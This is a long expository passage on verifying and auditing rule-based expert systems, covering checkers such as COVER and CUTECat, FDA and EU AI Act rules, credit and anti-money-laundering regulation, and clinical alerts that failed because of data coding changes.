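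Preece and colleagues at Concordia University in Montréal built a checker called COVER, which used two shortcuts to find gaps. It combined only conditions that the rules linked, and it tried small combinations first. For example, if no rule applied to children whose distance was unknown, COVER reported that gap once rather than repeating it for every age and income. On the rule base with 49 conditions, it generated about 11,000 combinations. Its reports were also shorter, because a full table would have described every gap with a value for all 49 conditions.

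### COVER on real systems

In 1994, Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* reported what COVER found in five systems that other people had built for real tasks. Three were in daily use and two were demonstrations. The developers had tested all five to their satisfaction and delivered them, so any error COVER found had survived ordinary testing.

Alun Preece's *Building the Right System Right* (1998) later gave counts for four of the systems. Size here means the number of rules or equivalent units.

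| System | Purpose | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR (NASA) | diagnosing faults | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES (3M) | choosing adhesive tape | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN (UK health service) | planning care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 (Bell Canada) | diagnosing faults | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Circularity, which the ONCOCIN checker did not look for, means that a chain of rules leads back to its starting point. Preece labels all these counts as anomalies, but they probably cover only those that proved to be errors. The table shows no gaps for DMS1, but the 1994 study describes one that COVER reported there, in which a technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown. The system asked about a replacement only after learning that the fuse had blown, so the case could not arise and the designer could dismiss it.

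One of the real errors was in NASA's system, which diagnosed faults in the jet-powered backpack that astronauts used for spacewalks. One rule required the automatic attitude control to be off and its gyroscope to be on, which was impossible, so the rule could never fire. The first condition should have been "on". A missing diagnosis is easy to overlook in testing because nothing visibly goes wrong.

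DISPLAN's conflicts were less obvious. One rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every item in the home assessment to "irrelevant" for them. "Going home" was one of those items, so the system could give it both values. Each rule is sensible on its own, and to notice the conflict a reader would have to remember the contents of a list elsewhere in the system.

Another DISPLAN error came from a change to the system. Under an old rule, a lucid patient had no problem with mental state. The developers later introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment. One new rule made mental state irrelevant for lucid patients, and another treated anything irrelevant as no problem. Together they led to the same conclusion as the old rule, which the developers had forgotten to remove. The advice was still correct, but anyone who later changed the policy would have had to find and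 change both versions.

Preece and Shinghal found that the quickest checks were probably the most useful. These looked for disconnected rules, such as one with a condition that nothing could ever satisfy or a conclusion that no other rule used, often because of a spelling mistake. They took seconds on every system, and the problems they found were usually genuine errors. Comparing pairs of rules also took seconds or a few minutes. Following every chain of rules took minutes on most of the systems and hours on DMS1. Longer chains would have taken far more time, but the researchers suspected that working systems typically have short ones.

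Some reports mostly flagged things that were not errors, because developers often wrote a general rule as a fallback for a specific one, or left out cases in which the system should do nothing. DMS1 contained pairs of rules that gave correct advice only because the engine tried the more specific rule first. The developers kept them because stating every condition would have made the rules longer. COVER could not check systems that use certainty factors, such as MYCIN and many of its descendants.

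The 1994 study could not show how many errors COVER had missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Other researchers have measured this by planting faults in a rule base and counting how many a checker finds. Preece reviews several such experiments in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. At the University of Minnesota, a simple checker that compared only pairs of rules found between 19% and 38% of the faults in a 41-rule system, depending on when in development the faults had entered. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found between 62% and 92%. The comparison favors testing, because the system was small enough to test exhaustively.

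A harder trial used a 207-rule system that supervised satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet describe three copies of the system, each seeded with about 25 faults that were devised without regard to what the tools could detect. A consistency checker found at least 35% of the faults in each copy. A completeness checker and a tool that generated test cases each found at least 27%. Together, the three tools found at least 61%, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Three copies are too few for precise estimates, but the small overlap is a good reason to use both checking and testing. An auditor should still expect some errors to survive both.

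### Tax and benefit law

Statutes often state a general rule and add exceptions, sometimes many articles later. A person coding a benefit has to work out which exception overrides which, and a mistake can produce the same conflicts and gaps as in ONCOCIN. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, lets the programmer write the general rule and its exceptions separately, as the statute does. The programmer places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, so that a lawyer can compare the two. An exception replaces the general rule when its conditions hold. The program stops with an error if two exceptions apply and neither overrides the other, or if nothing applies.

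Merigoux and his colleagues used the language to code the rules for French family benefits from the text of the law. When they compared their program's answers with those of the official implementation, they found a bug in the official version. This result is useful to auditors because a check of the official program for internal contradictions might not have found the bug.

A national benefit, like a large medical system, has too many combinations of conditions to list in practice. In 2025 Pierre Goutagny, Aymeric Fromherz and Raphaël Monat published CUTECat, a tool that searches Catala programs selectively. It runs the program on one invented household and records each condition tested. It then reverses one of those conditions, and a mathematical solver looks for a household that fits the new path. If the solver proves that no such household exists, the tool drops that path, which removes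 many of the meaningless cases that were a problem for the ONCOCIN checker. On the Catala version of French housing benefits, CUTECat generated hundreds of thousands of test cases and covered every branch of the code.

When two exceptions conflict in a case, the program stops, which exposes the conflict. When the program returns an amount, someone still has to decide whether the law requires that amount, so the tool's developers worked on making the generated cases understandable to lawyers. If the law uses a term whose application hasn't been settled in advance, the programmer has to choose a reading, and different readings can pass every check.

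### Errors that consistency checks miss

A consistent and complete rule base can still be wrong. If the cancer specialist had filled the two gaps in the cytoxan table with a dose ten times too high, the table would have had an answer in every row and no new conflicts. The old digitalis program's mistake about thyroid disease also contradicted none of its other rules.

The checks also cover only the conditions that already appear in the rules. The cytoxan table has three condition columns because the seven rules mention three conditions. If kidney disease also called for a lower dose but no rule mentioned kidneys, the table would have no column for it and the checker would report nothing missing. Similarly, a table of the bus-pass rules would have no empty row for the girl with two homes.

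COVER's shortcut makes this limitation a little worse. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1994), Preece acknowledges that COVER may miss a gap involving two conditions if the developer never linked them in a rule. He regards this as a version of a problem that all such programs have, because they inspect the form of the rules and have no information about the world. Developers can declare facts about the world, such as that no patient is both male and pregnant, but the program will have only the facts they think to declare.

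*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* argues that completeness checks, which look for every gap in the rules, are not very useful in practice, because most of the combinations they list may never occur. Experts tend to guess when asked about cases they have never seen, so filling every empty row could add rules that look certain but rest on speculation. For rare cases, a rule that refers the person to a specialist may be safer.

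### How well people read rule sets

When a program checks the rules, people still have to decide whether each rule is true and whether something is missing. Several experiments have tested how well people can do this by reading the rules.

The study closest to a real audit was done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry. The contractor SAIC planted faults in two expert systems for nuclear power and asked groups of developers and subject specialists to find them. Some groups only read the rules. Others also used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, or a simulation of a more advanced checker. Preece reports that the groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time and made half as many false reports. The groups with VERITE found 59% of the faults and those with the simulated tool found 69%, which suggests that the groups without a tool found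 only about a third, even though they could read every rule.

Later experiments used smaller rule sets and simpler questions. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues gave online participants sets of if-then rules about invented subjects, such as the food preferences of aliens. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the facts would alter it. The researchers varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts it defined, and how often it repeated the same conditions. Longer sets slowed people down, but additional concepts slowed them down most, and repeated conditions had less effect. Accuracy showed no such clear pattern.

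"Beyond walking distance" in the bus-pass rules is a concept of this kind. It shortens rule 3, but a reader has to look up rule 1 to know what it means. Defining more terms to shorten individual rules may therefore make the whole set slower to follow. The participants had no specialist knowledge and could see all the rules at once, so the results are weak evidence of how an experienced caseworker would cope with several hundred rules.

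How easily people can use a set of rules depends on its layout as well as its length. Johan Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, asked people to answer questions using the same kind of logic in different formats. People using decision tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those using trees or lists of rules, and most preferred the tables. People were slower and less accurate with larger versions. The ONCOCIN specialists also preferred the checker's tables to the rules themselves. A table of eight rows is a good way for an auditor to review a dose, but each further yes-or-no condition can double its length.

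## How regulators use visible rules

Regulators seldom read a whole rule base. More often they write laws that favour systems whose logic someone else, such as a doctor or a refused borrower, can check. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can escape regulation as a medical device if the clinician can review the basis of its advice. A US lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. In the European Union, regulation depends first on whether the software counts as artificial intelligence, and it is unclear whether expert systems do.

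### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Many devices need FDA clearance or approval before they can be sold. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some advisory software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion, but it is not legally binding. It was issued on 29 January to replace a 6 January version, with only a minor correction.

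Software escapes only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
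4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the input. A glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and illustrates it with examples. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can stay outside regulation. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of a decline is a device. A program that examines five successive intervals between heartbeats is also a device, even if it only recommends a follow-up test. A clinician's note, based on the heart trace, that a patient shows signs of atrial fibrillation is medical information,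 and software may use it to list treatments.

The exclusion therefore favours software that receives its input after a clinician, or a device that the agency does regulate, has done the difficult work of interpreting the raw signal. In MYCIN, for example, a physician looked at the stain and typed in the result. But the first criterion excludes data only by type, so it can admit false entries. A wrong diagnosis in a patient's record is still medical information, and software that relies on it can meet the first two criteria.

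Software can meet the third criterion if it lists treatment options, even in order of priority, but not if it gives a specific directive. Ordinary alerts about drug interactions and allergies also meet it. The 2022 version of the guidance treated software that gave a single answer as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program similar to MYCIN that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device.

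Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency has chosen not to regulate such programs but has not said that they meet the third criterion. It can reverse that decision.

### What the clinician must be able to check

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for and which patients it covers. They should list the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, and what quality they must meet. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the method. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and anything unknown, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

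A rule-based system can do much of this with its trace. In one of the agency's examples, a program checks the records of patients with kidney failure against practice guidelines and lists treatment options. It shows how each patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reports any expected item missing from the record. The bus-pass system did not warn that the distance was blank.

The same recommendations apply to other methods, and the agency names expert panels, statistical models and machine learning as acceptable approaches. In one example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 mammogram cases fails because clinicians cannot see which information it took from the record, which variables mattered most, or enough about the data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Another program, which ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, has clear inputs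 but fails because it neither provides the full studies nor identifies those that best match the patient. Hand-written rules can meet the law's requirements for clean input and reviewable logic more easily than most methods, but using rules does not in itself count in a program's favor.

Readable logic is not enough when a decision is urgent. The FDA treats any program as a device if it applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should receive a drug. The input is already interpreted, and the score might consist of a few simple rules, but the clinician has too little time to check them. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, which grows stronger under time pressure. The length of a forecast can matter for the same reason. The agency may be lenient with a program that estimates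 the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Faruq and Deoras, two FDA officials, explain in their 2026 presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the same program fails the fourth criterion if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

Two examples involve digoxin, which belongs to the digitalis family of drugs that Swartout's program advised on. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can remain unregulated. Software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific instruction in an emergency. By the same reasoning, MYCIN might well have been a device, since its builders had in mind patients too ill to wait for laboratory results.

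Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger see a more generous reading of the exemption, which the FDA adopted without seeking public comment. They note that the agency now appears to expect less detailed disclosure, since developers can summarize their approach and put the most useful information first. They welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, especially where nobody has properly validated a risk score.

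The disclosure question matters because clinicians, rather than the agency, review the reasoning of software that meets all four criteria. A clinician reads one recommendation at a time, much as a physician using MYCIN read a trace. This can expose a wrong fact about the patient, but probably not a conflict between rules like the one in the cytoxan table. As a safeguard, Congress let the health secretary bring a type of software back under regulation, after notice and public comment, if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

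### The European definition of AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer "how to generate outputs" from its input. Under Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but it does include "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A hand-written expert system fits both descriptions.

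The European Commission tried to clarify the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025. Paragraph 39 lists expert systems, inference engines and chaining among the techniques of AI. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example, a description that fits MYCIN almost exactly. Paragraph 40 repeats the exclusion for rules defined solely by people. Paragraph 46 applies it to basic data processing, such as a database search for customers who bought a certain product last month. Paragraph 48 adds programs that use classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by predefined rules. Paragraph 55, in a passage about self-driving cars, mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones in paragraph 39.

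The bus-pass system shows how awkward this line is. If a programmer writes its three rules as spreadsheet formulas, it looks like basic data processing. If the programmer gives the same rules to an inference engine that chains them together, paragraph 39 suggests that the system is AI. Both versions would give every child the same answer, but the second would be easier to audit. A developer who wanted to avoid the Act would therefore have a reason to choose the less readable design.

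Whether a system counts as AI under the EU AI Act makes little difference in most cases, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It matters most for uses that the law treats as high-risk, which include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and scoring creditworthiness. Providers of high-risk AI systems must, among other duties, manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable automatic logging and design for human oversight. An expert system that decides benefit claims would have to meet these requirements if it counts as AI but not if it is ordinary software, although other laws may still apply.

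*AI Act*, a European Commission web page introducing the law, justifies it partly on the ground that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. A rule-based expert system with a trace does not have that problem, which is a case for leaving such systems out of the law. But a readable rule can still be wrong, and courts have ruled against benefit formulas that people wrote by hand. A family that loses a payment through a bad rule needs documentation and human oversight as much as one that loses it through a bad statistical model.

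Critics of the guidelines find the line hard to apply, for different reasons. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the February 2025 draft, finds no obvious logic behind the examples. It suggests that officials may be separating "basic" rules from complex ones, regardless of who wrote them, but finds no clear boundary between the two. Conventus Law's *EU* objects that "logic-based" means little as a test because all computer programs use logic.

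The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to other passages, which remain in the July text. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls it "bizarre" to treat long use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The age of a method is a poor guide to the harm it can do, and MYCIN's methods would have a strong claim to exemption if age were the test.

Engineers face a similar difficulty. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, adopts an international standard's definition of an AI model as one that can infer results without being completely defined by human knowledge. The paper interprets this to include expert systems that reason over a knowledge base, but not systems that only apply a set of predefined rules. The bus-pass system could again fall into either group.

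The European Commission anticipates such problems in its guidelines, which say that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that each system needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Data Protection Report recommends that companies first ask whether a use would be high-risk, and only then whether the tool is AI. That order is sensible for auditors too, because it puts the effect on people before a technical question that may have no clear answer.

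The uncertainty will continue because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Lawmakers made the change through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

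The Act's grace period for systems already on the market may keep older systems outside the high-risk rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2026 amendment kept the grace period and clarified its scope. According to Data Protection Report, an unchanged system could remain exempt indefinitely unless a public authority uses it. Developers have to update a rule base whenever the policy changes, so few stay unchanged for long, and their exemption will depend largely on which updates count as substantial.

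### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, applies to a credit refusal whether a person, a rule or a statistical model produced it, so its application doesn't depend on what counts as AI. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

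Suppose a lender has a rule to refuse anyone who has been bankrupt in the past two years. The trace shows which rule fired, and the lender can copy the reason into its refusal letter. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if one factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor.

A score that combines twenty factors is harder to explain, because all twenty contributed. The commentary allows a lender to cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of other applicants. The comparison group can be everyone who applied or only those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. These groups can have different averages, so the same refusal could produce different lists of reasons, both acceptable. A lender has no such choice when a refusal rests on a single hand-written rule, but if several rules support the refusal, the lender has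 to decide which to mention.

The law requires roughly what MYCIN's trace could provide, but not the deeper explanation that Clancey found missing. A lender must disclose the actual reason (the commentary's example is the age of a car) even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain why that factor counted against the applicant.

Even a brief reason helps find bad data, because it goes to the person best placed to recognise a false fact. Someone who has never been bankrupt will know at once that a refusal for bankruptcy is based on an error. If the information came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy of the report and dispute it. A clinician reviewing software may also be able to spot an error, but may know less about the patient's history than the patient does.

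The EU's Court of Justice set a related standard in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman refused a cheap mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation must be one that an ordinary person can use, so a printout of several hundred rules could fail the standard as easily as an equation.

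### Bank models and suspicious transactions

Bank supervisors also have to decide which programs to check closely. In 2011 guidance, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Expert judgement could supply the inputs as long as the output was a number. This definition might have covered a MYCIN-style system that produced certainty factors, but not a simple yes-or-no rule.

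Under the guidance, regulators asked banks to check a model's design, data quality and results, and to keep monitoring the model in use. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told smaller banks that they could base the frequency and depth of these checks on their own risks, and that it did not require a full validation every year.

Some systems that look for money laundering may meet this definition of a model, and others may not. A typical rule raises an alert when a customer's cash deposits exceed a set amount within a set period, and an analyst then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. In 2021 US supervisors accepted that a simple tool that flags transactions above a fixed value might not be a model, though more elaborate monitoring could still be one. As in Europe, a system built from simple rules can receive less scrutiny under one regulatory category,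 even though a badly chosen threshold can affect thousands of customers.

The best-known American figures on false alarms come from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks. It reported that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Because several alerts can lead to one report, this does not mean that exactly 96% of the alerts were false. A report also records only a suspicion. Among banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of about 4% of reports led to one, though investigators may use a report without contacting the bank. The institute wanted to reform the reporting system, and its figures are now old, but they support the general complaint that these rules produce far more alerts than useful leads.

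When a bank's money-laundering alerts use a readable threshold, a supervisor can ask why the limit is $5,000 instead of $8,000. To answer, the bank can rerun past transactions and see how many alerts and how many genuine suspicions each limit would have produced. The rerun reveals little about laundering that the bank never discovered, so a higher limit can look better than it is.

### Known thresholds can be gamed

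People who can see a rule can also work out how to avoid it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and banks now use other rules to detect it. They generally show the details of those rules to supervisors but not to customers.

The danger of publishing a rule depends on what people have to do to satisfy it. A borrower who repays a debt to meet a lender's limit becomes a safer borrower, which is presumably what the lender wanted, but one who overstates their income changes only the record. Publishing is safest when the rule tests something hard to fake or easy to verify. In the bus-pass system, a parent who learned of the two-mile limit could give a grandparent's address, and the district would need to check addresses whether or not it published the rule.

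Secrecy also prevents outsiders from reporting errors in the rules. For transaction monitoring, it is a reasonable compromise to give an independent auditor full access while withholding sensitive thresholds from the public. This is much harder to defend for public benefits, because people need to know the conditions to make a claim.

### What an audit needs besides readable rules

An auditor needs access to the rules, but the laws on clinical software and credit give access mainly to the person affected by a decision or the professional making it, and even they do not normally receive the full rule base. An auditor also needs time, trained staff and, as the nuclear-industry experiment showed, suitable tools. The EU's delay in setting up national oversight shows that a law can require documentation well before anyone is ready to review it.

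The input data matters as much as the rules. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks it supervises to test their transaction monitoring from end to end, including how they code transactions, how data reaches the system, the logic of the detection rules and the output. They must also document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them. An auditor who followed that approach in the bus-pass office would compare the stored distances with a map and find the one entered in kilometres.

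Finally, someone needs the authority to order a correction. The 2011 bank guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to find a model's faults and influential enough to get them fixed.

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, among other charges. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated system left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. A check of the existing rules for contradictions could have missed this gap, because the unmonitored transactions never reached the rules. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring programme, but the bank made no substantive update to the system from 2014 to 2022.

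## Where messy records fail to match the rules

A rule tests a symbol, such as a number in a database field. A person or another program has to produce that symbol first. In the bus-pass office, a clerk does this by recording a child's journey to school as the number 2.6. This step can go wrong without any change to the rules, so an auditor who reads only the rules will miss the failure.

### How MYCIN controlled its input

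MYCIN left this step to a physician, who read the chart and typed the answers. Each kind of fact had a property called EXPECT, described in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, that specified which answers the program would accept. Some facts allowed only yes or no, some required a number, and others required an item from a fixed list, such as organisms. In 1975 the program had 65 kinds of fact, and Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that they covered everything clinically relevant.

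In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy points out that MYCIN printed whole sentences but its users typed only single words or standard phrases, so the program never had to interpret free-form English. A physician unsure of the wording could type two question marks to see every answer the program recognised.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, shows how much interpretation this left to the physician. One question requires a single yes or no about five risk factors for tuberculosis, including a positive skin test, scarring on a chest X-ray and close contact with an infected person. Another is how many days the patient has had abnormal neurological signs. The user types "7.2 hours", and MYCIN uses the typed unit to convert the answer to days. The bus-pass clerk who entered 2.4 for a distance in kilometres typed only the number, so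 the program had no unit to convert from.

McCarthy also reports that MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response" when a physician entered a bacterium that was not on its list. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was not understood until after the Stanford group had finished the program. McCarthy called MYCIN stubborn, and it could not help a patient with that infection, but the physician learned immediately that the program had not accepted the name.

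Some users disliked this controlled dialogue because they had to wait for the right question before they could mention a crucial symptom. Bonnet's *Strategies for Understanding Structured English* describes BAOBAB, an experimental program that let a physician type a medical summary and converted it into facts for MYCIN. BAOBAB printed its interpretation so the physician could check the facts before any rule used them. If a weight was outside the normal range for the patient's age, it prompted the physician to confirm the figure. When a physician typed that a patient drank six cans of beer every morning, it prompted the physician to say whether the patient was alcoholic, because MYCIN had no information about alcoholic drinks. BAOBAB also filled some gaps with default values, such as a normal temperature when the summary mentioned none, and displayed each one so the physician could correct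 it.

### One rule and six records

Hospital alerts now take many of their facts directly from electronic records, often without anyone confirming them first. A hypothetical rule might alert the doctor if a patient's potassium is above 6.0 millimoles per litre of blood, a level that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The rule checks a numeric field that the laboratory fills in under a particular code.

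| Record | Does the rule fire? | Should it fire? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result of 6.4 | yes | yes | no failure |
| The text "over 6" | no | yes | none, unless the engine logs an error |
| 6.4 under a new laboratory code | no | yes | none |
| 6.4 from a damaged sample | yes | no, the patient needs a repeat test | a visible alert that a doctor can question |
| No result | no | nobody can tell | none |
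| 6.4 mentioned only in a doctor's note | no | yes | none |

A nurse would understand "over 6", but the engine treats it as a string of characters. Depending on the engine, comparing that string with a number either causes an error or returns false. MYCIN would have rejected the entry and prompted the user again.

When red blood cells burst in a damaged sample, they release potassium, so the reading can be much higher than the patient's actual level. The number is still in the right field under the right code, so the trace would show a sound rule firing on it. If the laboratory replaced the number with a comment about the damage, the rule would receive text and would not fire.

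Values often appear only in notes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) states that most clinically relevant data are in unstructured notes. A doctor might write that another clinic measured the patient's potassium at 6.4 that morning, and the rule would have no access to that sentence.

The damaged sample causes a false alarm, so a doctor sees it, checks the result and may complain to the people who maintain the alerts. In the other failures the rule doesn't fire, which leaves nothing to trace, and the doctor sees the same screen as for a patient with normal potassium. An engine that logged failed rule conditions, as MYCIN did, could at least record that it had found no potassium value. But the log entry would be the same whether the value had a new code, the test was missing or the value was in a note. The first problem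 requires a change to the rule, the second a blood sample, and the third someone to read the note.

The same fault can also cause a false alarm when a rule checks for a missing record. Suppose another rule recommends a potassium test for any patient who has not had one in the past year. After the laboratory changes its code for the test, this rule will fire even for patients who had the test last week. The medical reasoning in both rules is still correct.

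### Arden Syntax and the curly braces problem

Hospitals that wanted to share rules ran into this problem early. Arden Syntax, a standard language for writing medical rules in a form any hospital can read, dates from April 1992. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* lists it as an active standard, last updated in August 2019.

Each rule is a separate file called a medical logic module, which contains enough knowledge for a single decision. According to HL7's *Arden Syntax*, a guide from the standards body Health Level Seven, a module has labelled places for its author, the responsible specialist, its state of validation, its purpose and its citations. An auditor could hardly ask for a better-labelled rule. The central lines of the potassium alert might look like this:

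```
data:   potassium := READ LAST {local database query};
logic:  IF potassium > 6.0 THEN CONCLUDE TRUE;
```

Hospitals can share a rule's logic, but each needs its own query because their databases and codes differ. Arden Syntax therefore leaves a space between curly braces for whatever the local system needs. In teaching material from Medexter, which sells software for the language, the braces contain a database query for the drug, dose and status in a table called "client". A hospital with a differently organised database would have to rewrite that query. Developers call this need for local rewriting the curly braces problem.

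A rule's logic can look complete to an auditor even when its query is out of date. Two hospitals can have identical, carefully reviewed logic while one hospital's query, written between the braces, still requests a retired code. The query determines whether the rule receives any data, and reviewing it requires knowledge of the local database as well as medicine.

Sharing rules can fail even within one organisation. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (2012) describes a hospital group whose staff wrote rules with several separate tools. One tool held 2,300 medication rules for the outpatient record system. These rules would probably have suited other settings, but someone would have had to copy them by hand. Most of the group's rules used local dictionaries, and the researchers considered it untenable to keep translating between them.

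A common data format would reduce the work. Medexter's *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* describes a proposal to use FHIR, a newer Health Level Seven standard for exchanging health data, as the data model for Arden Syntax. Modules could then request potassium the same way at every site. Each hospital would still have to match its own codes to the standard and update the matches whenever a laboratory or pharmacy changed something.

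### Alerts that stopped working

A well-documented failure of this kind involves amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can disturb the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that recommended a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the alert failed because the internal code for amiodarone in the hospital's record system changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009 and nobody updated the rule.

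At first the change had no visible effect. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the alert and it did not appear. The hospital fixed it the next day.

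The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for weekends. The alert fired 23,519 times during the fault, against an expected 33,293, so about 9,774 alerts were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient could trigger the alert many times.

The team then graphed the history of all 201 active alerts and found that another, for lead testing in two-year-olds, had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without entering any values for them to match. The system treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The researchers estimate that the system failed to issue 176,708 alerts over 850 days.

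A checker like COVER, which looked for conditions that nothing could satisfy, might well have caught the error in the lead rule. It would probably have missed the fault in the amiodarone rule, because 40 was still a valid code in some patients' records. Finding that fault required comparing the rule with the drug dictionary.

The lead alert was also hard to investigate. Staff had to record every change to a rule in a separate log, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. A second, automatic log was unreliable because of a software fault, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been.

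The other two failures at the hospital were false alarms, and users noticed them quickly. A software upgrade caused about 859,000 excess alerts in a few days, including recommendations of mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, an outside drug-classification service restarted with a database fault and stopped classifying any drug, including aspirin, as an antiplatelet. An alert meant for heart patients who were not taking an antiplatelet then fired for those who were, producing about 69,600 excess alerts in 19 days. Users began reporting these alerts almost immediately, but the technical teams took weeks to find the cause.

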